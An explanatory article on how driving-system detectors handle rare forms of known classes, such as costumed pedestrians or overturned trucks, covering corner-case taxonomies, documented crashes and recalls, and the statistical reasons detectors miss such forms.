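# Rare appearances of known object classes in driving data

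## What is a rare appearance of a known class?

Automated driving systems rely on a detector, a learned model that locates objects in data from cameras and other sensors and assigns each one a class, such as pedestrian, vehicle or traffic sign. A *rare appearance of a known class* is a member of one of these classes in a form that rarely or never appears in the detector's training data. Examples include a pedestrian in a costume, a person carrying a bicycle, a truck lying on its side, and a stop sign held by a road worker. Human drivers recognise these at a glance, but a detector may miss or misclassify them even if it reliably finds ordinary pedestrians, trucks and signs.

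Engineers usually call such failures *corner cases* or *edge cases*, broader terms that also cover escaped animals, blinding sun and drivers who ignore stop signs. Rare appearances are one narrow category of these cases, and they have been hard to fit into the published definitions.

### What a detector learns from

Two small electric cars collected the public driving dataset nuScenes in Boston and Singapore, each carrying six cameras, five radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025, *nuScenes Revisited*). A detector working on such data receives camera images and a cloud of points where the laser hit something, from one moment or a short stretch of time. It returns a list of entries, each with a box (position, width, length, height and heading), a class, and a confidence score, which is supposed to rise with the chance that the entry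 is right. *nuScenes Revisited* defines the task as locating objects from a set of predefined classes, so a detector of this kind can report an object outside those classes only under a wrong name.

A class label is the name a human annotator gives an object in the training data, chosen from a fixed list. In nuScenes, that list had 23 classes. For the detection task, *nuScenes* (Caesar et al., 2020) reduced them to ten. It merged similar classes, so that adults, children, construction workers and police officers all became "pedestrian", and it dropped classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations, including animals, strollers and wheelchairs. According to *data card nuScenes*, the dataset has 208,240 boxes for adults, 2,066 for children, 787 for animals and 503 for wheelchairs. The robotaxi company Waymo uses only four classes in its public dataset: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs.

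Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its boxes and classes match the annotators' as closely as possible across the whole collection. The model learns what a pedestrian is from whatever patterns help it match the pedestrian boxes, rather than from a written definition, and in nuScenes about 95% of those boxes show adults. *Training coverage* means the number and variety of training examples of a given form. It can be close to zero for a form even when the class has plenty of examples. For example, two hundred thousand adults may include nobody dressed as a dinosaur.

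An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and traffic, in which a driving system is meant to operate. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) point out in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that present systems need narrow domains, limited to specific weather, road types and geofenced areas. These limits do little to exclude rare appearances of known classes. An operator can keep its cars off the road in snow, but they may still encounter pedestrians in Halloween costumes or an overturned truck on a dry street at noon.

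### Elephants, fallen trees and low sun

A detector with the ten nuScenes classes cannot correctly label an elephant on the road, because none of its classes fits. When it misses a pedestrian in a costume, it fails to assign a class it does have. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) made this distinction in *CODA*, a dataset of 1,500 road scenes with unusual objects, by separating objects of novel classes, such as dogs and strollers, from "novel instances of common classes". They observed that a detector trained only on the common classes cannot identify a dog at all, whereas it should identify an unusual cyclist but often does not.

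Rare appearances of known classes are easily confused with novel classes. The introduction to *CODA* groups a runaway tyre with an overturned truck as things a detector may miss, though only the truck belongs to a common class. More than 90% of the nearly 6,000 objects in the dataset are of novel classes, so a result on the whole dataset mostly reflects performance on those. The two problems also need different fixes. A detector that misses an elephant needs a new class, or some way to register an obstacle without naming it, while one that misses a person in a costume needs more examples under an existing label.

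A tree blown across the road by a storm is a known object in an unusual place. It still has bark and leaves, but its appearance is also somewhat unusual because it lies on its side, while most trees in driving data stand upright. A costumed pedestrian on a crossing is in a usual place but has an unusual outline and colours.

*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) calls an object *rare* if a model handles it badly because it had too few examples to learn from, and *hard* if the sensor data are ambiguous. Low sun, a dirty lens or motion blur can make an ordinary pedestrian hard to detect, while the image of a rare object can be sharp. The paper also introduced a useful name for the subject, the *intra-class long tail*, meaning the many forms within one class that are each rare but together not negligible. Its examples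 are pedestrians in Halloween costumes and vehicles of irregular shape. Counting labels reveals a long tail of classes, as with the 503 wheelchairs, but not the tail within a class, because a pedestrian in a costume is counted as just another pedestrian.

A person carrying a bicycle shows that the borders between these categories are loose. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) defines a "person" as a human who would rely mainly on their legs to move, including someone pushing a bicycle, and a "rider" as one who relies on a device. It labels a bicycle without its cyclist separately. By those rules, a commuter with a bike over one shoulder is a person plus a bicycle, both known classes. The person has a rare appearance, a human outline with a wheel at head height, but the bicycle is a known object in an odd place, like the tree.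 The bicycle's frame also covers part of the body, which causes some of the same problems as a poor image.

Whether an object belongs to a rare class or is a rare form of a known class can depend on the dataset's list of labels. For *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), annotators searched more than 423,000 driving images for 90 rare categories, including vehicles with a bicycle on the roof and people with sticks or crutches. A person on crutches therefore belongs to a rare class in SearchAD but is a rare form of pedestrian under the ten-class list of nuScenes. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) makes a similar point about children and construction workers, who are separate classes in some datasets but arguably subclasses of pedestrian.

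The hand-held stop sign is even harder to classify. Cordts and colleagues count a sign as a traffic sign only if a state or city authority installed it. An annotator who followed that rule to the letter would leave out a sign held by a worker, which would put it outside the known classes, like the elephant. Whether something is a rare appearance therefore depends on the list of classes as well as on the object. A workable test is whether the annotators' instructions would give the object an existing label, and whether few or no training examples under that label look like it.

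### The five levels and the missing slot

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte and colleagues, 2019) defines a corner case as a "non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) keeps that definition and sorts corner cases into five levels, from the least to the most complex to detect in theory. Its examples are meant to guide teams that want to record such situations.

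| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | All or part of the image is faulty | Overexposure at the end of a tunnel; a leaf on the windscreen |
| Domain | The whole setting looks different | Piles of snow along the street; left-hand traffic after the Channel Tunnel |
| Object | A single object is anomalous or new | A bear in a residential street; a person on crutches |
| Scene | Known objects occur in an unusual place or number | A fallen tree; a demonstration |
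| Scenario | The difficulty unfolds over a series of images | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

Glare, fallen trees and elephants each have an obvious place in this scheme, but a rare appearance of a known class does not. The object level comes closest, but it mixes different kinds of cases. Its examples include a bear, which has no class in an ordinary detector, a person on crutches, who is a pedestrian, and the shadow of a pedestrian still hidden by a wall. A team could therefore fill its object-level quota with bears and lost cargo without ever recording a person in a costume.

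The scene level, which covers known objects in unusual locations or numbers, fits these cases no better. An overturned truck is on the road, where trucks normally are, and one person with one bicycle is not an unusual number of either. Only the hand-held stop sign could count as a known object in an unusual location, and only if the annotator accepts it as a traffic sign.

Later versions of the scheme did not add the slot. Heidecker and colleagues extended it to lidar and radar and grouped the levels into a sensor layer, a content layer and a temporal layer. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) reproduces a chart of that extension, in which the object-level examples are a dust cloud, an animal and lost objects. None of these is a familiar class in an unfamiliar form. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for the planning part of driving systems, still cites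 both versions and simply uses the phrase "unusual objects".

In 2025, Schmidt and colleagues raised the more basic objection that the levels are based on examples people find difficult or strange, without considering what the training data contain. Their best example is the rush-hour traffic jam, which Breitenstein and colleagues list as a scene-level anomaly. BMW and Daimler have sold systems that drive themselves only in traffic jams, so for these systems a jam is the normal case.

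Their replacement divides corner cases into two kinds, both defined by probability under the training data. Here *y* is the label, *x* is the whole image and *x′* is the patch of the image that shows the object. A *semantic* corner case is local. The label and anything like the patch hardly occur in training (P(*y*) ≈ 0 and P(*x′*) ≈ 0), but the image as a whole looks familiar (P(*x*) > 0). An example is a bear on an ordinary street. A *covariate* corner case is global. The labels are familiar (P(*y*) > 0), but the image as a whole is not (P(*x*) ≈ 0), as when fog covers a street and every training image shows clear air. Fog stops being a corner case once developers add foggy images to the training set.

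This is an improvement because it ties the definition to something that developers can measure and change, but it does not cover the costumed pedestrian. In their prose, Schmidt and colleagues count unknown variants of known categories as semantic cases. Their formula, however, requires the label itself to be nearly absent from the training data, and "pedestrian" is one of the most common labels. The covariate formula does not fit either, because the street around the costume looks normal. The costumed pedestrian fits a third combination, which the paper does not name: P(*y*) > 0, P(*x′*) ≈ 0 and P(*x*) > 0, meaning a familiar label, an unfamiliar patch and a familiar scene around it. This is about as exact a definition of a rare appearance as the notation allows.

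### Rare for whom?

The safety engineer Phil Koopman also defines rarity relative to the training data. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman (2026) calls anything that the training data under-represent or leave out an edge case, however common it may be in the world. For example, heavy parkas are common for months in a cold city, but a dataset recorded in summer contains almost none, so a person in a parka is a rare appearance for a detector trained on it. Real datasets such as Cityscapes have similar gaps. Its *Dataset Overview* lists spring, summer and fall as the recording seasons, always in daytime and in good or medium weather. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

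Embacher and colleagues also judge rarity by data rather than by the world at large. They note that pets are common in daily life but appear in very few driving images. However, they measure rarity against driving data in general, while Koopman measures it against the training data of one particular system. By Koopman's measure, the same parka can be ordinary for a system trained in Norway and an edge case for one trained in Arizona. No list of rare appearances therefore holds for every system, and an outsider who does not know a system's training data cannot say for certain what belongs on its list.

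Koopman's term is much wider than rare appearance, since it also includes rare events and untrained combinations of ordinary things. It is probably too wide in one respect. Koopman holds that any mistake by an automated vehicle, unless caused by an equipment defect, shows by definition that the vehicle met something it was under-trained on. Taken literally, this rules out the hard cases of Jiang and colleagues, such as a pedestrian almost entirely hidden behind a van, where more examples might not help. It also lets people infer under-representation from a failure, which is of little use to anyone trying to find the gap beforehand.

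Including combinations is easier to defend, and the stop sign example is the best argument for it. Koopman compares two scenes, each with a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all common in training sets. In one, a person rests a hand on a fixed signpost, and the vehicle should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. In the other, a construction worker holds the pole, and the vehicle should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The scenes differ in whether the pole is fixed in the ground, and a detector could label every object in both correctly without reporting that.

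## What has happened when cars met familiar things in unfamiliar forms?

The most closely documented crash of this kind happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving system and employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. After the crash, Uber gave federal investigators the data the system had recorded, including the class it had assigned to the woman at each moment. Few other cases have such a record, and the public evidence is more often a recall filing of a few pages, a company blog post or footage from a traffic camera.

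### A pedestrian pushing a bicycle

The road was dry and had street lighting. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) when the woman began to cross where there was no crosswalk, with the bicycle at her left side. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what followed in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or, if it was unknown, "other". The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and all the later labels came from the lidar.

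| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
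| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its way |

The system tracked the woman until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its "bicycle" label was half right, since the Cityscapes labelling rules would make her a person plus a bicycle. According to ISHN's *Self-driving Uber had six seconds to avoid fatal collision*, the NTSB's preliminary report described a simpler sequence, from unknown object to vehicle to bicycle. The final report shows the labels switching back and forth, and this switching contributed heavily to the crash.

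This was because Uber's software predicted where an object would go by combining its earlier positions, called its *track history*, with a "goal" that depended on its class. The usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's class changed, the software also discarded its track history and treated the object as if it had just appeared.

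A few successive positions would have shown that the woman was walking from the median towards the car's lane. But each time the software changed her label, it erased those positions and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software used the goal attached to that label and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The "bicycle" label lasted for about a second, from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and the prediction was wrong throughout. Keeping the track history might therefore not have been enough without also changing the goals.

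A steady "pedestrian" label would probably have helped. The software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, but it could predict that they would cross from their observed speed and direction if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around what it treated as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, the woman was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. Avoiding her now required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 m/s². In such emergencies, Uber's system delayed braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over, but it didn't warn the operator when the delay began. If braking at the limit still could not prevent the crash after that second, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as possible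 to reduce the impact.

The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 metres from her and moving at 43 mph. By simple arithmetic, if it had instantly braked at Uber's own limit, it would have hit her at under 20 mph. This is a best case, because real brakes take time to build up force, but it gives an idea of how much the braking rules mattered even after every label had been wrong.

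Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it could not show whether the factory system would have recognised a person with a bicycle.

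Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, came closer to answering that with a physical test. It drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy that crossed the road pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reported that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. A production safety system from 2017 could therefore respond to a form that Uber's far more elaborate system never labelled correctly.

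The bicycle's contribution to the wrong labels is less clear. In its account of the recorded data, the NTSB wrote that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalking. In its analysis, the agency treated the wrong class and the missing jaywalking goal as separate problems, and attributed the wrong class to the general difficulty of identifying objects. It did not blame the bicycle in either passage. The software twice chose the label "bicycle", so the wheels and frame very likely contributed, but the published data are not enough to separate their effect from that of the location.

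A later test by Uber gives better evidence that the sensor data were good enough. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the recorded data through a version of its software from September 2018. This version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. In the terms of Jiang and colleagues, the case looks rare rather than hard, because the same data supported a correct answer. But Uber had changed many things at once, and its engineers knew which crash they were replaying, so it is unclear from this test whether more training examples made the difference.

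The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The agency also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision. Uber could have foreseen people crossing between junctions, since its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators had occasionally met such pedestrians.

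Uber's crash records contain one other possible rare appearance. Uber's cars struck something in only two of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode. In one of those two, the car hit a bent bollard that leaned into its lane. Uber's software could only have classified a bollard as "other", so it would have ignored the bollard unless it stood directly in the car's path. A bollard that leaned partly into the lane might not have counted as directly in the path, though the records do not include the label the software gave it.

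### An overturned truck in Taiwan

On the morning of 1 June 2020, a delivery truck rolled over on National Highway 1 in Taiwan and came to rest on its side across two lanes. Nine minutes later, a Tesla drove into its roof. According to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020), the Tesla's driver told police that he had set Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, to 110 km/h and had expected it to slow down or stop for obstacles. He braked at the last moment, too late to avoid the truck. Nobody was seriously hurt.

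Traffic cameras recorded the crash, but how the Tesla's software labelled the truck, if it did, is not public. CleanTechnica's *The Latest "My Tesla Ran Into A Really Big Truck While On Autopilot" Kerfuffle* (2020) pointed out the next day that nobody had analysed the car's data recorder. Only the driver's word supports the claim that Autopilot was in use, and Tesla declined to comment on it when the technology writer Brad Templeton asked.

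Templeton, in *Tesla Autopilot slams into truck; this one is strange* (2020), suggested that the truck's form was part of the problem, because Tesla's training images probably included plenty of the backs of trucks but few trucks lying on their sides. A Tesla owner quoted in the Taiwanese press made a similar guess about the truck's odd shape.

Other explanations do not depend on the truck's rare form. The simulation company Cognata recreated the scene and found that the camera exposure might have been too bright, turning the white truck into a featureless blob. That would make it a hard case, and more pictures of overturned trucks might not have helped much. The truck should have returned a strong radar signal, but Tesla's radar could not always tell an object in the lane from one beside the road. The road also curved to the right, so hedges and other objects in the median lay straight ahead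 of the car. A system that braked for every stationary object its radar detected would have braked for those too. A car expert quoted by the *China Times* said that Tesla's automatic braking worked only for moving vehicles and gave at most a warning for stationary ones.

The Tesla also did not slow down for the truck's driver, which is the best reason to doubt that the truck's form was the only cause. He was standing in the inside lane to warn traffic and had to jump out of the way. A person standing upright in daylight is an ordinary form of a very common class, though a motorway is an unusual place to find one. Templeton found this failure so strange that he wondered whether Autopilot was on, but concluded that it probably was. The radar explanation would account for the car failing to detect both the man and the truck, while a lack of training on overturned trucks would account only for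 the truck. The two failures could have had different causes. On the available evidence, the truck's rare form is a plausible but unconfirmed contributor.

### A towed pickup and a bending bus

In Phoenix, Arizona, on 11 December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, straight along a turning lane in the middle of the road. The pickup's front wheels, now at the back, were turned to one side, so it travelled at a constant angle and stuck out into the next lane. The first Waymo car came up behind and touched the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car soon hit the pickup in much the same way. Both Waymo cars were empty and nobody was hurt.

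Waymo later filed a recall covering 444 of its driving systems, after it had already updated the software on every car. Because Waymo owns its whole fleet, the recall was mainly a public defect report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), describes the defect as an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) blames a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup.

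Both descriptions suggest that the software had located the pickup but was wrong about where it would go. Neither gives the class the software assigned or the path it predicted. Still, the unusual form mattered more clearly here than in Taiwan, because Waymo's definition of the defect specifies a towed vehicle with its rearmost wheels turned, travelling at a persistent angle to the vehicle in front. An ordinary tow does not look or move like that. But the form apparently disrupted the prediction of movement, so a detector with perfect labels might not have prevented the crash.

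Waymo called such an encounter exceptionally rare, and its cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a driver by the time of the recall. Yet two of them hit the same pickup within minutes. All of Waymo's cars in the area could make the same mistake, and the pickup was still on the road when the second one reached it. An estimate that treats each encounter as independent would understate the risk of a second collision.

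A crash in San Francisco nine months earlier looks similar at first. On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned mainly by General Motors, hit the back of a city bus at about 10 mph. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. An outsider might reasonably have guessed that the software had failed to recognise this unusual kind of bus.

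According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 300 driving systems, the software had detected both sections of an articulated bus as it pulled out from a stop. The rear section then completely hid the front one. The software kept tracking the hidden front by prediction, and it predicted that the front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow. But the bus was slowing down. Although the rear section was in plain view in front of the car, the software gave too much weight to the section it could no longer see, and the car braked too late.

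Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* adds that its cars met buses like this every day and that this car had recognised that the bus could bend. That recognition contributed to the failure. Software that treated the rear of the bus as a separate, rigid vehicle might well have braked in time, because it would have had no hidden front section to track. More training pictures of articulated buses would not have addressed the error. Cruise traced the problem to a January 2023 software release and installed a fix on all its cars two days after the crash.

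### Cones, closed lanes and hand signals

The recalls of 2026 affected many more vehicles and involved temporary signage. Road workers close a lane with cones, and police officers direct traffic by hand when the lights fail or a crowd leaves a stadium. In both cases familiar objects serve as a sign or a traffic light, like the worker with the hand-held stop sign in Koopman's example.

In July 2026, Waymo filed a recall because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons. The software might fail to recognise the construction zone, which is a perception failure, or give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which is a planning failure. The report joins the two reasons with "and/or", which leaves open how often each occurred.

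The problem returned in the autumn, when at least eight Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the risk, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. California banned Waymo from its freeways that month, partly because the cars failed to recognise closed lanes properly. Waymo then filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs the traffic. Wilkins put the number of recalled cars at more than 4,400.

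These cases of misread signage are weak examples of rare appearances. Traffic cones are common objects and one of the ten classes in the nuScenes detection task. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the cones looked unusual. The cars misinterpreted what a row of cones meant for the lane ahead, which could happen even if the detector labelled each cone correctly. If the training data contained few such arrangements, these are edge cases in Koopman's wide sense but not rare appearances.

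The same applies to an officer directing traffic, who looks much like any other pedestrian but whose gestures override the lights. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, described a related incident in which a California Highway Patrol car drove slowly from side to side across a freeway with its lights on to hold back traffic, and a Waymo car tried to pass it. The patrol car was an ordinary vehicle behaving in an unusual way. Hogan also asked how a robotaxi should respond if it loses sight of the officer, or if the person waving it through a red light is not an officer, and better recognition of cones and uniforms would not settle either question.

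The two 2023 fixes targeted very specific situations, a vehicle towed at a particular angle and a bus with its front section hidden. Closed lanes come in far more arrangements, which may be partly why the 6 November update did not end the problem.

### Gaps in the evidence

Tempe is the only one of these cases with a published sequence of labels. Every explanation of the Taiwan case came from people outside Tesla, who worked from video and general knowledge of the technology. Companies have the data and write the recall filings, but the filings can be very brief. In the filing on the towed pickup, the box for the cause of the defect contains only "NR", for "not reported".

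Perception errors are also hard to separate from errors later in the system. The Cruise crash was entirely a prediction failure, and the Waymo cars that hit the pickup may have detected it correctly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025, describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again too soon. Counting all of these as failures to recognise an object would greatly overstate how often unusual forms confuse detectors.

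A car that correctly identifies a person carrying a ladder generates no report, and neither does one that briefly mislabels the person without hitting anything. Companies publish their total mileage, but outsiders can't tell from it how many costumed pedestrians or overturned trucks the cars met, so they can't work out a failure rate for such forms. Thatcham's dummy test came closer to what is needed, because the testers chose the form in advance and would have recorded a success as readily as a failure.

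Even the Tempe evidence probably became public only because the car hit the woman. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid her or at least reduce the impact. If the operator had braked in time to avoid her, the software would still have produced much the same wrong labels in the seconds before, but they would probably have stayed in Uber's internal logs.

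## Why does a trained detector miss forms it has seldom seen?

A detector can miss nearly every example of a rare form and still score very well, because its training and its test scores both rely on averages. Training reduces the average of a *loss function*, which measures the mismatch between the detector's output and the annotators' labels. A pedestrian in a costume is one example among hundreds of thousands, so missing it barely changes the average.

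### A hundredth of a percentage point

Suppose that people carrying ladders make up 1 in 10,000 pedestrian examples, a share of *p* = 0.0001. *Recall* is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and overall recall is a weighted average:

*R* = (1 − *p*) × *R*(ordinary pedestrians) + *p* × *R*(ladder carriers)

If the detector goes from finding every ladder carrier to finding none, overall recall falls by *p*, or 0.0001, which is a hundredth of a percentage point. A dataset the size of nuScenes would contain about 21 examples of this form, and these could well show the same person in successive frames.

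An engineer would not notice such a drop in a test score. With 10,000 test pedestrians and a recall of 90%, chance alone moves the result by about 0.3 percentage points, thirty times the size of the drop. If the test pedestrians are a random sample, there is also a 37% chance that none of them is carrying a ladder.

The loss function gives rare forms somewhat more weight than recall does. A common version takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. An ordinary pedestrian assigned a probability of 95% adds about 0.05 to the total loss, while a ladder carrier assigned 1% adds 4.6, or about 90 times as much. But all the ladder carriers together account for less than 1% of the total, so the training program can reduce the average loss more by improving slightly on ordinary pedestrians.

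Averaging explains why a failure on a rare form adds so little to the training loss and why testers overlook it. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because modern models are large enough to fit their rare training examples as well as their common ones.

### Learning from one example

Image classifiers often get 95% to 100% of their training examples right but only 50% to 80% of new ones. They even fit examples that annotators labelled wrongly, which textbooks treat as a fault. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that a model has to fit its training data this closely to perform well when much of the data is in the long tail.

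Feldman's theory treats each class as a mixture of *subpopulations*, some much more common than others. The class "bird", for example, contains many species, photographed from different angles and in different surroundings. A training set will include only one example of some subpopulations and none of others. The model may be unable to label members of a subpopulation reliably until it has trained on at least one of them.

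Feldman also gives an exact definition of memorising. For a training example *i*, it compares models trained with and without that example:

mem(*i*) = Pr[correct on *i*, trained with *i*] − Pr[correct on *i*, trained without *i*]

If models label a picture of a person in a dinosaur costume correctly 90% of the time when it was in their training data, and 20% of the time when it was not, the value is 0.7. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when this value is above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

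Memorising a single example pays off if its subpopulation has a frequency of around 1 in *n*, because the model will probably meet other members later. It is nearly useless if the example is a freak that will hardly ever recur. But one example is not enough to tell which it is, so a model that ignores all the freaks will also ignore forms that do come back. Feldman's main result puts a price on this:

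error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples that the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is, in effect, the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in the training data. Feldman calculates it for a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A model that fails to fit these examples will have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which is about 15% with ten equally common classes.

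If Feldman's theory applies to driving data, a detector can handle a form with one or two training examples only by memorising them, and it has nothing to memorise for a form with none. Methods that limit memorising should also harm rare forms most. Feldman cites privacy-preserving training, which prevents a model from memorising individual labels. A model trained this way scored 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same model trained normally. The theory predicts a similar loss of accuracy from compressing a model, which developers often do so that it can run on a car's computer.

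It is less certain how much of this applies to pedestrians. The theory assumes that the model cannot work out the label from other examples, but a person in a costume still has two legs, walks at a normal pace and may be on a crossing, and these familiar features may be enough to identify them. Feldman also describes subpopulations as products of the model's internal representation, so they need not match human categories, and "people in costumes" might be one subpopulation or many. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, describes it as unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) offers a more hopeful extension, proposing that a model can combine rare features it has memorised separately. A detector trained on costumes and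 crutches in different pictures might then recognise a costumed person on crutches.

### Yellow means sign

When the training data lack a form, the model applies the patterns that worked on other forms. Some of these patterns are *shortcuts*, cues that predict the label well in the training data but have little to do with what the object is.

One example is the early perception system that had trouble with people in bright yellow. According to Koopman, fair-weather data without yellow raincoats can lead a system to classify anything yellow as a road sign. In such data, the rule "yellow means sign" gives the same answers as the more careful rule "a flat yellow panel on a post means sign", so the loss function cannot favour the careful rule. A single example of a person in a yellow raincoat would separate the two rules, and a few hundred would add a large loss for the simpler one. Koopman's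 account is only a few sentences long and gives no test figures, and the cause is his team's inference.

Koopman also asks what a car would do about a student with a large stop sign printed on a T-shirt. The picture of the sign could outweigh the evidence for a pedestrian. The training data may contain plenty of stop signs and students, but no example showing which label to choose when the two appear together like this.

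### Why the confidence score can stay high

A detector's confidence score does not measure how familiar an object is, so unfamiliar objects do not reliably get low scores. Many classifiers compute a raw score for each class and then convert these scores into shares that add up to 100%. If a person in a yellow raincoat gets raw scores of 4 for "sign", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "background", the usual conversion gives "sign" about 94%. The calculation includes no measure of how far the image is from the training data.

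In a simple model that separates two classes with a straight line, the score rises with distance from the line, so an input far from all the training examples can get a higher score than a typical one. Training pushes scores towards the model's real success rate only for inputs like those in the training data. Koopman considers over-confidence on edge cases a natural tendency of machine learning. In one of his examples, a damp road falls between a cluster of training examples on dry roads and another on wet ones. A model trained on these could arbitrarily treat the damp road as fully dry or fully wet.

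Low scores can be dangerous too, because a detector produces many candidate boxes and discards those that score below a threshold. If a costumed pedestrian scores 30% and the threshold is 40%, the planning software receives no entry for the pedestrian, just as it would if the road were empty.

### A person and a bicycle compete for one detection

A detector can miss a person with a bicycle, even with strong evidence that something is there, if it splits its score between several classes. Suppose it gives the same patch of the image 35% for "pedestrian", 30% for "cyclist" and 25% for "bicycle". These add up to 90%, but with a threshold of 40% the detector reports nothing. *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset of Mobility Aid Users* (Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for people with walking aids, whose scores can be split between "pedestrian", "wheelchair", "crutch"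 and similar classes. The paper proposes arranging the classes in a hierarchy, so that an uncertain detector can fall back on the general class "pedestrian".

The next step can also remove one of the two objects. Because a detector usually finds the same object several times, many designs keep the box with the highest score and delete others that overlap it too much. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Some systems apply this rule only within a class, while others apply it across classes, so a higher-scoring "bicycle" box can delete an overlapping "pedestrian" box.

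The viewing angle affects how likely a detector is to delete one of two overlapping boxes. When a person 1.8 metres tall pushes a bicycle 1.7 metres long, their boxes overlap by only about 0.3 from the side, so a detector with a typical limit of 0.5 would keep both. From the front or behind, the bicycle's box lies almost entirely inside the person's, and the overlap comes close to that limit. Some newer detectors learn to report each object once and have no separate deletion step, but they still need examples to learn that a person with a bicycle should produce two boxes.

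Annotators also have to choose how to divide such pairs. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) labelled a dataset recorded in a Montreal car park. They used three boxes for a person pushing someone in a wheelchair: one for the pair, one for the person pushing and one for the person seated. Uber's software in Tempe gave the woman and her bicycle a single label.

A carried object also hides part of the body. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on pedestrians in different poses and found that hidden joints in the lower body reduced detection more than a hidden head or upper body. A bicycle frame in front of someone's legs therefore covers the joints that matter more for detection.

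### Which failures more data can fix

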